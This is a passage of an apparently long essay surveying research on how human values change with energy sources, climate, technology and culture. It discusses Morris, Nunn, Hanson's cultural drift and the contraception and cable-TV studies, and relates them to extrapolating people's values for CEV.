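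The evidence is broad but rough. According to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Morris compares the three kinds of society on violence and on political, economic and gender inequality. Foragers, for example, seem to die violently at far higher rates than people in modern societies. But the foragers anthropologists have met already lived in a world with farmers and factories, and contact with these may have changed what the foragers valued. The evidence about farmers is mostly what literate people chose to write down. Few peasants could write, so it is hard to know whether they admired their lords or just thought it unwise to complain.

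Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union are also awkward cases for Morris, because they burned a great deal of coal without coming to value equality or peace. He could answer that both regimes are gone and the liberal democracies are still here, as selection would lead us to expect. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any society with the wrong values might not have failed yet. Morris does offer critics one way to prove him wrong. He picked hierarchy and violence partly because they interested him, and he says that other kinds of value might not follow the pattern.

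If he is right, philosophers looking for one perfect system of values are wasting their time, and the values people now hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon, at which point people will abandon them for some fourth system.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Morris in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a chapter of the same book. She separates the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold, and says that Morris's history concerns only the former. A farmer who thinks that women should obey men thinks so because he believes it is true, not because it suits a society that lives on wheat. The belief also helps to hold his village together only as long as he thinks it is true, so it isn't clear what would happen to him or the village if he came to agree with Morris. Korsgaard had made a related complaint earlier, in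 *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), where she argues that accounts of how morality evolved neglect people's capacity to do something because they think they ought to.

Morris says in his closing chapter that he can't find any real moral values apart from the ones people somewhere hold. He accepts that biology gave everyone some core values, including fairness and love, but he thinks people interpret even these according to how they get their energy.

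They are partly answering different questions. Morris could be right about what caused every moral belief in history without having shown that none of them was better than another. The disagreement still matters a good deal for CEV, because if people can judge the values their society gave them and sometimes reject them for good reasons, it makes sense to ask what they would conclude after more thought. But if reflection only ever adjusts people's values to fit their society's energy supply, we should study future energy sources instead to learn what people will value in 2200.

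### When it pays to follow tradition

By 1982 Greece had plenty of oil and electricity, yet Morris counts the old man's values as largely those of a farmer. Values evidently lag behind circumstances. Nunn (2022) explains why selection might produce this lag in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*. Relying on tradition can be an effective strategy, and it persists in equilibrium, but just after the world changes it leaves people with habits that don't fit.

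A small model, adapted and simplified from the one in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) by the economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, shows how this works. In every generation, one behaviour is right and gives a payoff of 1, while any other gives 0. With probability *d*, conditions change between one generation and the next, and everything the parents did becomes wrong. Some people work out the right behaviour for themselves, which lowers their payoff by *c*, so they always get 1 − *c*. The rest copy a random adult from the previous generation, which takes nothing off their payoff. Let *x* be the share of people who copy.

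A copier does well only if conditions haven't changed and the adult she copies was right. Averaged over many generations, the chance of this is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *x*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *d*)).

If copying does better than working things out, it spreads, but then more of the adults are copying out-of-date behaviour and copying gets worse. The population settles where the two do equally well, that is, where the expression equals 1 − *c*. Solving for *x* gives

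*x* = (*c* − *d*) / (*c*(1 − *d*)).

Following tradition is more useful when conditions change little from one generation to the next. Suppose that working things out for oneself carries a penalty of 0.3. If conditions change in one generation out of ten, about 74% of people follow tradition. The share falls to 42% if they change in one out of five, and to zero if they change in three or more out of ten.

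The same model produces the lag. When 74% of people follow tradition, all of them are wrong in the generation when conditions change. If conditions then stay the same, the share of people who are wrong falls to 55% in the second generation, 41% in the third and 30% in the fourth. The strategy these people use still does as well on average as any other.

Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea with reconstructions of past climate, which scientists make from natural records such as tree rings and ice cores. They measured how much average conditions differed from one generation to the next over many centuries. Year-to-year weather wouldn't have tested the idea, because villagers can have an occasional bad harvest and still live in the same conditions as their grandparents. They then matched these measurements to the places where the ancestors of today's populations lived.

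Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors had lived through more changeable climates said in surveys that tradition mattered less to them. Their societies had also held on less firmly to old customs about women's work and marriage. To rule out the effects of living under different governments, Giuliano and Nunn looked at the children of immigrants to the United States. Those whose ancestors came from steadier climates were more likely to marry within their group and to speak its language at home. Among Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada, those from steadier climates were more likely to have kept their languages.

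These are average differences between populations, and places with steady climates may differ from other places in ways nobody measured. But the pattern turns up in such different settings that the general idea seems likely to be right. It concerns how quickly people's values respond to change, not what those values will be.

A newer study, *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025), models parents as passing on a view of how much climate matters, not information about the climate itself. A family that moves would then keep its concern, and moving should make no difference except by exposing people to a different climate. The link between ancestral climate and present beliefs holds when the sample is split by whether people had migrated. This is some evidence that cultures transmit values as well as facts, though a belief about how important something is lies somewhere between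 a value and a fact.

### The plough

A value can outlast its original cause by centuries. The usual example comes from *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) by Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, which tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Where people farmed with hoes, women did much of the work in the fields. Ploughs and the animals that pulled them took more strength to handle, so men did the ploughing and women worked more at home. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural and kept believing in it after the reason for it had gone.

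Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn used ethnographic records to find out which peoples had traditionally farmed with the plough. The descendants of plough users have less equal views about men and women today, and fewer of the women have paid jobs or take part in politics. This could be because societies that already favoured men were quicker to adopt the plough, so the researchers also compared places by which crops would grow there. Ploughing helps much more with wheat and barley than with sorghum and millet, and a people's attitude to women can't affect which grain suits their soil. The result held in this comparison, and also among the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws as their neighbours but whose ancestors farmed differently.

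This supports Morris but also poses a problem for him. He treats farmers as one stage, yet wheat farmers and millet farmers seem to have left their descendants with different values. How people get their energy may be too coarse a description of the circumstances that shape their values.

It also complicates the rule from circumstances to values. A woman's views about work may depend partly on what her great-grandparents grew, so an extrapolator needs to know her history as well as her circumstances. How the extrapolator should use this history depends on why the value has lasted. In the copying model, an out-of-date value fades if conditions stay the same, so the extrapolator could just imagine people having enough time to catch up. But suppose that a country whose people expect mothers to stay at home also ends its school day at noon. Mothers there have a practical reason to stay at home,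 their daughters see them doing it, and the expectation may never fade. Nunn's survey *History as evolution* (2022) includes such path dependence among the things that an evolutionary approach helps to explain. In that case, more time wouldn't lead the descendants of plough farmers and hoe farmers to the same values.

### Concern for outsiders under threat

Some responses to circumstances may be much quicker because the rule is inside each person, as it is in the water flea. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell apply this idea to concern for outsiders. They think evolution gave people a flexible disposition, whereas many writers have argued that evolution made humans tribal, so that any morality that includes strangers goes against our nature. According to Buchanan and Powell, people grow up suspicious of outsiders and keep their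 concern for their own group where there are signs that outsiders bring disease, compete for food or attack. Where life is safe and there is enough for everyone, that concern can expand a long way.

In the terms used here, this is a conditional adaptation. It would have served people's ancestors well, since strangers were sometimes a threat and sometimes useful partners for trade or marriage. It also fits the fact that people in rich and peaceful countries have extended rights to foreigners and even to animals, though these countries differ from others in many ways besides safety. Buchanan and Powell think these gains are fragile because war or an epidemic could reverse them. A politician who falsely persuades people that immigrants carry disease may set off the same response as a real epidemic.

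Conflict doesn't always narrow people's loyalties, however. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, argues that ecology and ways of getting food first shaped people's readiness to cooperate, more in some societies than in others. Conflict and social stratification then produced large-scale cooperation in the societies where its beginnings already existed. The two views are compatible, because ten villages under attack may learn to treat each other as one people while coming to hate the attackers more. But "threat shrinks concern" is too simple, since the effect depends on whose concern is meant and for whom.

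Extrapolation is difficult here because the same people may have two sets of considered values. When asked what they owe to foreigners, they say a great deal in safety and very little during a war. Knowing more settles some of these cases, since people who learn that the immigrants aren't carrying disease lose their reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the case where the danger is real. Most of us would prefer the answer that people give in safety, and there are decent reasons for this, such as that frightened people reason badly. But Buchanan and Powell's biology doesn't supply those reasons, because the suspicious response is as much an adaptation as the generous one.

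### Galor, Klemp and Wainstock on cultural variety

How well a society can adapt its values may depend on how varied those values already are. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) build a general theory on this idea in *Cultural Evolution*. When people moved to new places or their economies changed, their inherited traits no longer suited their circumstances. Cultures then adapted as parents changed what they passed on to their children, people picked up traits from their neighbours, and groups or individuals with better-suited traits did better. The theory makes three predictions. Societies should differ more in culture if their ancestors' environments differed more. Differences in how diverse prehistoric populations were should also have made cultures differ more, because they left some societies better able to adapt than others. And societies descended from more diverse populations should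 still be more diverse internally, even though a shared environment and shared norms make people more alike.

They tested these predictions on folklore, music, drawings of common concepts, and the spread of norms, values and attitudes, and report that the results support the theory. An earlier paper, *Roots of Cultural Diversity* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2024), illustrates how such tests work. It starts from the fact that humans spread out of Africa in steps. At each step, a small group left to found a new settlement and took with it only part of the parent group's diversity. Populations farther from East Africa along migration routes are therefore less genetically diverse, and the hypothesis is that they are also less culturally diverse.

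Among Indigenous ethnic groups, a group 10,000 kilometres farther from East Africa had 59 fewer motifs in its folklore (the average was 87) and 10 fewer musical features (the average was 76). The folklore effect is suspiciously large, since a linear trend would leave a group about 15,000 kilometres farther away than average with no folklore. Motif counts also depend partly on how many tales people wrote down.

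The test closest to values compares children of immigrants who were born in the same European country but whose parents came from different places. Galor and colleagues measured how much survey answers varied within each group. Going from the nearest ancestral homeland to the farthest, a difference of 20,000 kilometres, lowered this variation by 27% of its average. That would move a group from the median to the 29th percentile, which is noticeable but leaves most of the differences between groups to other causes.

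The measure shows how much people disagree, but does not show which values they hold or whether those values suit their circumstances. It therefore gives more direct support to the claim that ancient accidents still affect the variety of people's values than to the claim that variety helps a society adapt. If the second claim is also true, two societies in identical circumstances could respond differently because one had a wider variety of values to draw on, so circumstances alone would not determine a society's values.

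### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the modern world is losing the variety that adaptation needs. In an argument that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes at length, he claims that humanity's great advantage is natural selection acting on our ability to copy one another. Selection keeps a culture well adapted only if there are enough different cultures and enough of them fail, compared with how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures change for other reasons. Hanson thinks all four conditions have got worse.

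Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and these are now merging into one culture that the world's elites share. Because of wealth, health and peace, cultures hardly ever die any more. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years for over a century, so circumstances change very quickly. People also admire activists who change the culture for reasons that have little to do with whether it will survive. Robin Hanson calls the result cultural drift. He applies the term only to things that one person or firm can't easily vary alone, such as norms about marriage. Technology and business practice still improve quickly, because a company can try out a new way of making shoes and go bankrupt if it doesn't work.

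In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that rapid change has made people's values more abstract. A rule such as "plant after the first new moon of spring" goes out of date, whereas "be sensible about planting" doesn't. But abstract values are harder to copy. A girl can see whether her mother rests on Sundays, but she has to guess from her mother's behaviour what it means to be true to yourself, and her brother may guess differently. If everyone learned from twenty different neighbours, many of these errors would cancel out, but when a whole generation learns from the same few films and songs, they all make the same error. Hanson concludes that if you dig deep enough into a person, you should expect to find inherited goals that don't fit together very well, which bears directly on CEV.

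His main evidence that culture has gone wrong is low fertility. He expects population to fall and innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years. The descendants of small, insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, would then take centuries to repopulate the world. He has said he doesn't think this scenario is very likely, only more likely than any other equally specific one.

Differential fertility, meaning that people with some values have more children than people with others, is a powerful force if it continues. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that doubles every twenty years, the rate Hanson gives for the Amish and Mennonites, while everybody else's numbers stay the same. The group would outnumber everybody else in about 270 years. But this growth depends on children keeping their parents' values. If an extra quarter of each new generation left, the group would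 need about 450 years to become the majority, and if an extra half left, it wouldn't grow at all. Small changes in how attractive the outside world is to teenagers could therefore matter more than the birth rate.

The argument that a falling population would end innovation is also weak. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results "are not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd, a founder of the study of cultural evolution, thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size, and says he would worry more if the population were down to 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mostly agrees with Boyd, and adds that machines could replace the missing researchers. Hanson accepts that cheap enough human-level AI would keep innovation going, but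 doubts that it will come in time. That doubt looks more pessimistic now than it did even a year or two ago. Even if AI kept innovation going, it wouldn't by itself stop the drift in values.

Low fertility may not be evidence of cultural drift. A couple who could raise four children and choose to have one are behaving maladaptively in the biological sense, but that doesn't mean anything has gone wrong in their culture. People never evolved a desire for descendants as such, so people with the same desires as their ancestors may have fewer children once they have reliable contraception. Fertility has also fallen in countries with very different religions and politics. If their norms were drifting at random, we would expect some to drift towards larger families. The common direction suggests that these countries are responding to something they share, such as expensive schooling or better jobs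 for women. Hanson can reply that they share an elite culture. Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't work out how much each contributes from the birth rate alone.

### Whether being adaptive is a reason to keep a value

Even if Hanson is right that modern values won't last, it is not obvious who should mind. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online forum post, points out that he asks people to look at culture from the outside. From that viewpoint, the Amish replacing liberal societies is just ordinary selection. The losses he fears, such as less liberty and innovation, are losses only to someone who already has modern values. The post concludes that he could have left out the theory and simply said that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad.

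This seems a little unfair, because the theory, unlike a list of birth rates, explains why the trend might continue and why it would be hard to reverse by argument. But the post is right that the theory itself gives no reason to prefer values that last.

Hanson replies that any other long-term goal requires adaptive behaviour, because a lineage without it soon dies out. This is true, but it makes adaptiveness an instrumental value. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, believed in celibacy, and nearly all their communities have died out. Shakers who wanted the sect to last forever had a good reason to recruit more people, and perhaps to reconsider celibacy, but those who cared only about living a holy life had no such reason, and the sect's falling membership would have given them no new evidence about holiness.

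Hanson's cultural drift also differs from value drift, which is change that isn't a response to better reasons or information. Many people turned against slavery because they had heard arguments and read what slaves had been through. If they weren't responding to any pressure on their society's survival, the change was cultural drift in Hanson's sense but not value drift. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500, and notes that most people alive then would have been horrified by women voting. An extrapolation that excluded every change not favored by selection would exclude abolition too.

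## How technology and values change each other

Coastal villagers who come to value sharing are adapting to a natural environment, but most people today live in circumstances that other people created, often on purpose. For example, a campaigner who wants women to be free to study and work funds research into contraception, and her granddaughter takes for granted a way of life that the campaigner might have found shocking. On the feedback-loop account, values and circumstances constantly change each other in this way, so circumstances may never stay the same long enough for values to adapt fully.

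Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024) defends a strong version of this view, arguing that values are never in equilibrium. Each value can be interpreted in several ways. Freedom, for example, can mean that nobody interferes with you, or that nobody has the power to. People also have to trade values off against each other, so even a slight push from a new technology may change how a society interprets or ranks them. The post compares this to Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. But particles in a bowl of water can jitter for years without leaving it, so the comparison is compatible with values that never move far.

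### How a technology can change what people value

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six mechanisms by which technology can change what people believe and do about right and wrong. These mechanisms affect people's decisions, relationships or perception. The paper leaves open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

Some technologies give people a new option. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body working after the brain had stopped, so surgeons could use organs that would previously have died with the patient. Most ethicists eventually concluded that this was permissible, and the debate produced a new definition of death, brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, points out that concepts like this one help determine a technology's moral effect. The ventilator might have had a different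 effect in a society that kept defining death by the heartbeat.

Technology can also make an existing option easier or harder to choose. Insulting a stranger takes less nerve in an anonymous comment than face to face, which weakens the norm of politeness. Cheap cameras can strengthen an old norm. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends with little risk of being found out, but now one of them may film her.

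Technology changes people's relationships. Transport and telephones bring people into contact with distant strangers, and they then have to work out what they owe those strangers. New machines also change what people expect of each other. On one account, washing machines and ready meals cut the time housework took, so more women could take paid jobs, and eventually people expected them to. Sceptics reply that washing machines mostly raised standards of cleanliness and left women doing more laundry, and Danaher and Sætra don't take a side.

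Technology can also shift power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and hang up on a sales call. Nobody had to persuade the salespeople that honesty mattered. But it isn't clear that they came to value honesty more, since lying may just have stopped helping them sell cars.

Finally, technology can change values by changing what people perceive. Ultrasound shows expectant parents a foetus that they could previously only imagine, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that this leads them to see it as a possible patient. The effect depends on what they already believed, so the same technology can push two people's values further apart. A woman who thought the foetus deserved protection probably becomes more convinced, while another may see a patient whose suffering she could prevent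 by ending the pregnancy.

This list is useful for thinking about an invention in advance, but it doesn't show how large the effects are. A smartphone plausibly works through all six mechanisms at once, and it is very hard to say how much each contributes.

### Replacing values and reordering them

Suppose surveys find that the share of people who put privacy ahead of convenience has fallen from 60% to 30% in twenty years. People may have given up one value and adopted another, which *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) calls the Simple Change Model, but the paper argues that values can also change in other ways. It draws on a 1967 paper by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who distinguished abandoning a value from rescaling it (ranking it lower or higher against other values) and from redistributing it (different members of society coming to hold it).

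The survey result has several possible explanations. People may have stopped caring about privacy, or they may care about it as much as ever but have come to care more about convenience. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and older people who valued privacy died and were replaced by younger people who value it less. Or values may not have changed at all. A man who clicks "accept" on every tracking request may value privacy as much as his father did, but his father never had to give up anything to keep it.

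An extrapolator should treat people who still care about privacy but now rank convenience above it differently from people who have stopped caring about privacy. The first group would presumably be glad of a service that offered both, while the second wouldn't value the added privacy.

Nickel adds two patterns. In emergent value change, people acquire values for a new activity without giving up old ones. His example is a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful company online. The teenager had no earlier values about the internet to replace. Values like these can stay separate from a person's other values for a long time. Many people accept monitoring at work that they would resent at home, and notice the conflict only when they start working from home. Someone trying to extrapolate such a person's values would find two conflicting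 views on monitoring.

In differential value change, a technology shifts the values of different groups in different directions. Nickel suggests that social media does this when it shows people mainly opinions like their own, though scholars still dispute the mechanism. He also thinks that a new technology can leave people so unsure what to think that different places end up with different rules for arbitrary reasons, which would be path dependence. He admits that researchers still need to test whether his categories fit real cases.

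### Contraception and premarital sex

Contraception is one of the most widely discussed cases of technology changing values. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that 6% of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with 75% in 2002. It also notes that opinion followed behaviour. In 1968, only 15% of women told pollsters that premarital sex was not wrong or only sometimes wrong, although about 40% of 19-year-olds had had it. By 1983, 45% of women held that view and 73% of 19-year-olds had had premarital sex.

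The risk of pregnancy fell over the same period. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use an estimate that a sexually active teenager had a 72% chance of becoming pregnant within a year in 1900 and a 28% chance in 2002. These figures are averages across sexually active teenagers, including those who used no contraception. Danaher and Sætra cite a larger fall, from over 85% to under 5%, presumably because they compare no contraception with effective contraception.

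In the economists' model, a young woman begins a sexual relationship if what she gains from it is greater than

*p* × (*S* − *P* + *H*),

where *p* is her chance of becoming pregnant during her teenage years, *S* is the shame she would feel about having a baby outside marriage, *P* is how much her peers' behaviour reduces that shame, and *H* is the harm to her earnings and marriage prospects. The model assumes that relationships take up only part of those years, which gives a *p* of about 45% in 1900 and 20% in 2002. If the terms in brackets add up to 10, the expected cost falls from 4.5 to 2 even if nobody's sense of shame changes.

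But shame does change, because parents produce it. They care about their daughter's later standard of living, and teaching her to be ashamed takes time they could spend on something else. The benefit of a little more teaching is proportional to *p*², because shame deters less when pregnancy is unlikely and because a relationship the parents prevent would have led to a baby only with probability *p*. Between 1900 and 2002, *p*² fell from about 0.20 to 0.04, so this part of the parents' incentive shrank by a factor of five.

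Safer sex also gave parents a reason to instill shame, because more young women were now close to the point of indifference, where a little extra shame would have changed their decision. In the model, the two effects cancel out until the 1980s, and then parental effort drops steeply. The stigma therefore stays almost constant for eighty years and then collapses, although contraception had been improving fairly steadily. If real values behave like this, a long period without change is weak evidence that a value is stable.

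Churches and states had a financial reason to discourage births outside marriage, since they often had to support the children. In eighteenth-century Ireland, churchwardens employed women to collect abandoned babies and leave them in a neighbouring parish. In New Haven, premarital sex accounted for 69% of criminal cases between 1710 and 1750. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues extend their model to include an authority that makes parents feel disgraced if their daughter has a baby outside marriage. This authority also makes less effort as the risk of such a birth falls.

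For comparison, France's civil code of 1804 stopped officials from asking who a child's father was, and at about the same time its hospitals had to start accepting abandoned babies. In 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had probably come to the city to hide their pregnancies.

In the basic model, premarital sex rises from 26% to 64%. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also ran it with parents' behaviour held fixed, which shows how much of this 38-point rise came from weaker shame. The modern figure would be 53% if parents still instilled as much shame as they did in 1900, and the 1900 figure would have been 43% if parents then had instilled as little as modern ones. Weaker shame therefore accounts for 11 to 17 points, depending on the comparison, and safer sex accounts for the rest.

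These numbers should be treated with some caution. The model starts at 26% when the real figure was 6%, and adding the church lowers this only to 17%. No data exist on how much time parents spend teaching shame, so the economists assumed it was proportional to the time mothers spend with their children on education and recreation. They do have some direct evidence that shame matters. In a survey that followed American teenagers from 1994 to 1996, those who scored one standard deviation (a typical difference) lower on shame were about five percentage points more likely to have had sex for the first time by the second interview.

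The model takes better contraception as given, so it describes only how technology changes values. In the case of the pill, values also changed technology. Katharine McCormick, an heiress who had campaigned for women's suffrage, paid for much of the research, and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger connected her with the scientists. Both had wanted women to control their own fertility long before the pill existed.

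The pill itself, however, had only a "very marginal impact" on teenagers, because few of them used it. The rise in the share of teenagers using any method, from 40% to 80%, probably mattered more. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues give the birth control movement some of the credit for this rise, because it spread knowledge of contraception. So people with particular values helped reduce the risk, and in the model the lower risk weakened the stigma. The model doesn't test whether the weaker stigma then led to still better contraception. It may well have, since people are more likely to buy contraceptives when they aren't ashamed to ask for them.

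Some of the results might have surprised the campaigners. In the basic model, the share of young women who become pregnant before marriage rises from 11.7% to 13.1%, because the number who risk pregnancy grows faster than the risk itself falls. Danaher and Sætra report the economist Marina Adshade's argument that births outside marriage lost much of their stigma as they became more common.

A single story of chastity giving way to freedom leaves out the experience of Black Americans. Nickel points out that they had only recently, and insecurely, regained control over having children after slavery ended. For them, birth control arrived alongside forced sterilisation, and both contributed to stigmatising Black fertility.

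### Cable television in Indian villages

The contraception case relies on a model because nobody can observe a twentieth century without contraceptives. Cable television allowed something closer to an experiment because it reached some Indian villages earlier than others. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly over three years. The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 villages across four states and Delhi, and 21 of the villages first got cable during the second or third year. Jensen and Oster compared how women's answers changed in those villages with how they changed elsewhere. Because they compared each woman with her own earlier answers, lasting differences between villages can't explain the results.

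After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They reported more say in household decisions. More girls enrolled in school, and fertility fell, mainly because women waited longer between births. Jensen and Oster calculated that some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. The changes appeared in the same year as cable, which is fast for attitudes that many scholars consider deeply rooted.

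Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results, but found several problems. Cable had essentially no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the women surveyed. Jensen and Oster thought one of the six questions about beating concerned a wife whose family hadn't provided the expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Cable had changed answers to this question the most, and without this question the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable had no effect on whether women rejected beating in every situation.

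A more basic doubt is whether the answers show what the women believe. A woman who has watched a lot of television may have learned that educated city people disapprove of wife-beating, and the interviewer probably looks to her like one of them. She might give the approved answer without having changed her view. School enrolment and births are harder to misreport out of politeness, so they are better evidence of real change. But Iversen and Palmer-Jones found errors in how Jensen and Oster had constructed the enrolment data. They also calculated that the survey had little power to detect effects of this size, which makes it more likely that a positive result is a fluke.

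Cable probably changed something for some educated women, but the study can't show whether it changed their values or only their idea of what other people think.

### When a loop settles

Some simple arithmetic shows how two things that influence each other can either settle down or run away. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that values and technology each have a resting point, and let *v* and *t* be how far each is from it. In every generation, each keeps 0.8 of its own deviation and picks up 0.1 of the other's:

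*v*(next) = 0.8*v* + 0.1*t*

*t*(next) = 0.1*v* + 0.8*t*

Adding the two lines shows that the sum *v* + *t* is multiplied by 0.9 each generation, and subtracting them shows that the difference *v* − *t* is multiplied by 0.7. Both shrink toward zero, so values and technology return to their resting points. Suppose a war pushes values 10 units from their resting point while technology is still at its own. One generation later, values are 8 units away and technology is 1 unit away. After ten generations, both are less than 2 units away.

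Now suppose values and technology each pick up 0.3 of the other's deviation. Each generation, the difference between the two deviations is halved, but their sum grows by 10%. After the same war, the deviation in values falls from 10 to 8, then to 7.3, and stays at about 7.3 in the third generation. It then rises, passing its original size by the eighth. Someone who studied only values, and only for the first three generations, would have concluded that they were settling.

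At the dividing line of 0.2, the sum stays constant and both deviations end up at 5. The war has a permanent effect even though neither deviation grows without limit, which is a simple form of path dependence.

If the two influences differ in strength, their product determines whether the loop runs away. When technology passes 0.4 to values but values pass only 0.05 back, the largest factor is 0.8 + √(0.4 × 0.05), or about 0.94, and the loop settles. If values don't affect technology at all, the loop can't run away, however strongly technology affects values. So evidence that technology changes values, which is most of the evidence there is, can't show by itself that the two are in a runaway loop.

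The contraception model does include an estimate of the strength of a smaller loop. When more young women have sex before marriage, their peers feel less shame and are more likely to do the same. This influence is far too weak to cause runaway change. Removing it from the model lowers the modern figure from 64% to 61%, and doubling it raises the figure only to 66%.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also suggest that stigma may carry over very little from one generation to the next, because the sexual revolution was so quick. This would make a runaway loop less likely, since values that carry over less are easier to change but also return to their baseline faster. If values kept only 0.5 of their deviation while technology kept 0.8, each would have to pass on about 0.32 of its deviation to the other, instead of 0.2, before deviations grew.

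A technology can also strengthen a value that then limits the technology. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that some people think surveillance has made privacy nearly obsolete, while others think it has made privacy more precious. Suppose the second group is right, and people who value privacy more respond by restricting surveillance. With links of 0.3 and −0.3, the deviations swing back and forth but shrink by about 15% each generation. A backlash can therefore stabilise a loop in which deviations would otherwise keep growing.

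Growth of 10% a generation can't continue forever. The share of people who accept premarital sex, for example, can't exceed 100%, and a society that has left one resting point may settle at another. A harder problem is that some technologies keep improving whatever a particular society thinks of them, so the resting point for its values keeps moving. Anyone extrapolating those values has to forecast the technology as well, or choose a point at which to hold it fixed.

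### Whether tastes change at all

All of this assumes that values change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining behaviour as if everybody had much the same tastes and these tastes never changed. They attributed changes in behaviour to changes in prices, incomes, information and the abilities people build up through experience. On their view, a woman who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more because practice has made her better at listening, while her underlying tastes stay the same.

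The contraception case fits this view fairly well. A mother who forbade her daughter to have sex in 1900 and one who did not object in 2000 may both have wanted their daughters to have good lives. If so, the first mother's disapproval was only an instrumental value. The economists' model also holds constant parents' concern for their daughters and the range of young women's desires. The cable study can be read in a similar way. Village women may always have wanted to be safe from their husbands, and may have learned from television that women elsewhere expect to be.

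If Stigler and Becker are right, extrapolation is much easier than the feedback-loop account suggests. It would mostly mean working out what people would choose if they knew more, and people with the same knowledge would want much the same things. An extrapolator would still have to specify prices, because people with constant tastes choose differently when prices change.

A mother teaches her daughter shame to protect her, but the daughter simply feels that having a baby outside marriage would be disgraceful, without thinking of this as a belief about risk. A value that was instrumental for one generation has become basic for the next. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a teenager moves from a country with poor contraception to one with good contraception. In their model, she is less likely to have sex than her new classmates, although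 they face the same risks. If only prices and information mattered, the difference should disappear once she had learned the local facts.

This is a prediction, but the children of real immigrants do seem to differ in similar ways, as Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found for the descendants of plough farmers. Stigler and Becker could reply that upbringing leaves people with different stocks of experience, as listening to music does. But if they can add a hidden stock whenever they need one, no behaviour could count against their theory. A fair test requires them to say beforehand what the stock is and how quickly it wears off.

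One such test would be to see what happened if contraception became unavailable and everybody knew it. If tastes are constant and there is no hidden stock, behaviour should soon return to what it was in 1900. If shame has weakened, behaviour should return only part of the way until parents have raised a new generation. In the economists' model, young women raised with modern levels of shame but facing the risks of 1900 have sex in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for those raised in 1900.

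In the economists' model, public opinion lags because each woman keeps the view she formed in her youth, and the average moves as older women die. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share of women who approved of premarital sex actually rose from 15% to 45% in fifteen years. Suppose older women's views stayed the same and 73% of the women who came of age in those years approved, which is probably an overestimate. These younger women would still have had to make up about half of all women by 1983, and they didn't. Many older women must have changed their minds, or at least the answers they gave in surveys.

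Stigler and Becker would say that these women noticed that sex had become safer for the young. To check this, a pollster could have asked them in 1968 and again in 1983 about an unmarried couple in their sixties who live together. Pregnancy was never a risk for such a couple, so better contraception gives nobody a direct reason to judge them differently. If women who condemned the couple at first had later accepted them, it would be hard to explain why without saying that their values had changed.

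## Whether values are converging across people and countries

Children learn some of their values from their parents and some from other people they watch. If they learned mostly from other people, we might expect those who live in the same country or watch the same films to grow more alike. Groups could live side by side for centuries and keep different values if children learned mostly from their parents.

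### How children learn what to want

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, ask how people acquire basic values that they weren't born with, and they describe two ways.

One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes attractive because it regularly comes just before something good. In one experiment, rats saw a signal before they got sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar by giving it to them with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the signal but no sugar. They can't have been using the signal to get sugar, so they must have come to want the signal for its own sake, which means an instrumental value had become a basic one.

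People can learn this way by watching others. Children who had seen other children get a reward after a visual signal were later more likely to do things that produced the signal, even when no reward followed.

The other way is imitation. Children aged three to five got plastic discs for correct answers on a task, but the discs didn't affect their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, getting discs improved their performance on a new task. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as the children working out that the others wanted discs and adopting the same goal.

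When a society changes, these two kinds of learning can favor different values. The Black Death cut Europe's population by a third, which let peasants bargain harder with their landlords, and some historians think this led peasants to want freedom and autonomy. Imitation slows such changes because at first most of the people a child could copy still hold the old values. It might also explain why some taboos survive long after they stop benefiting anyone.

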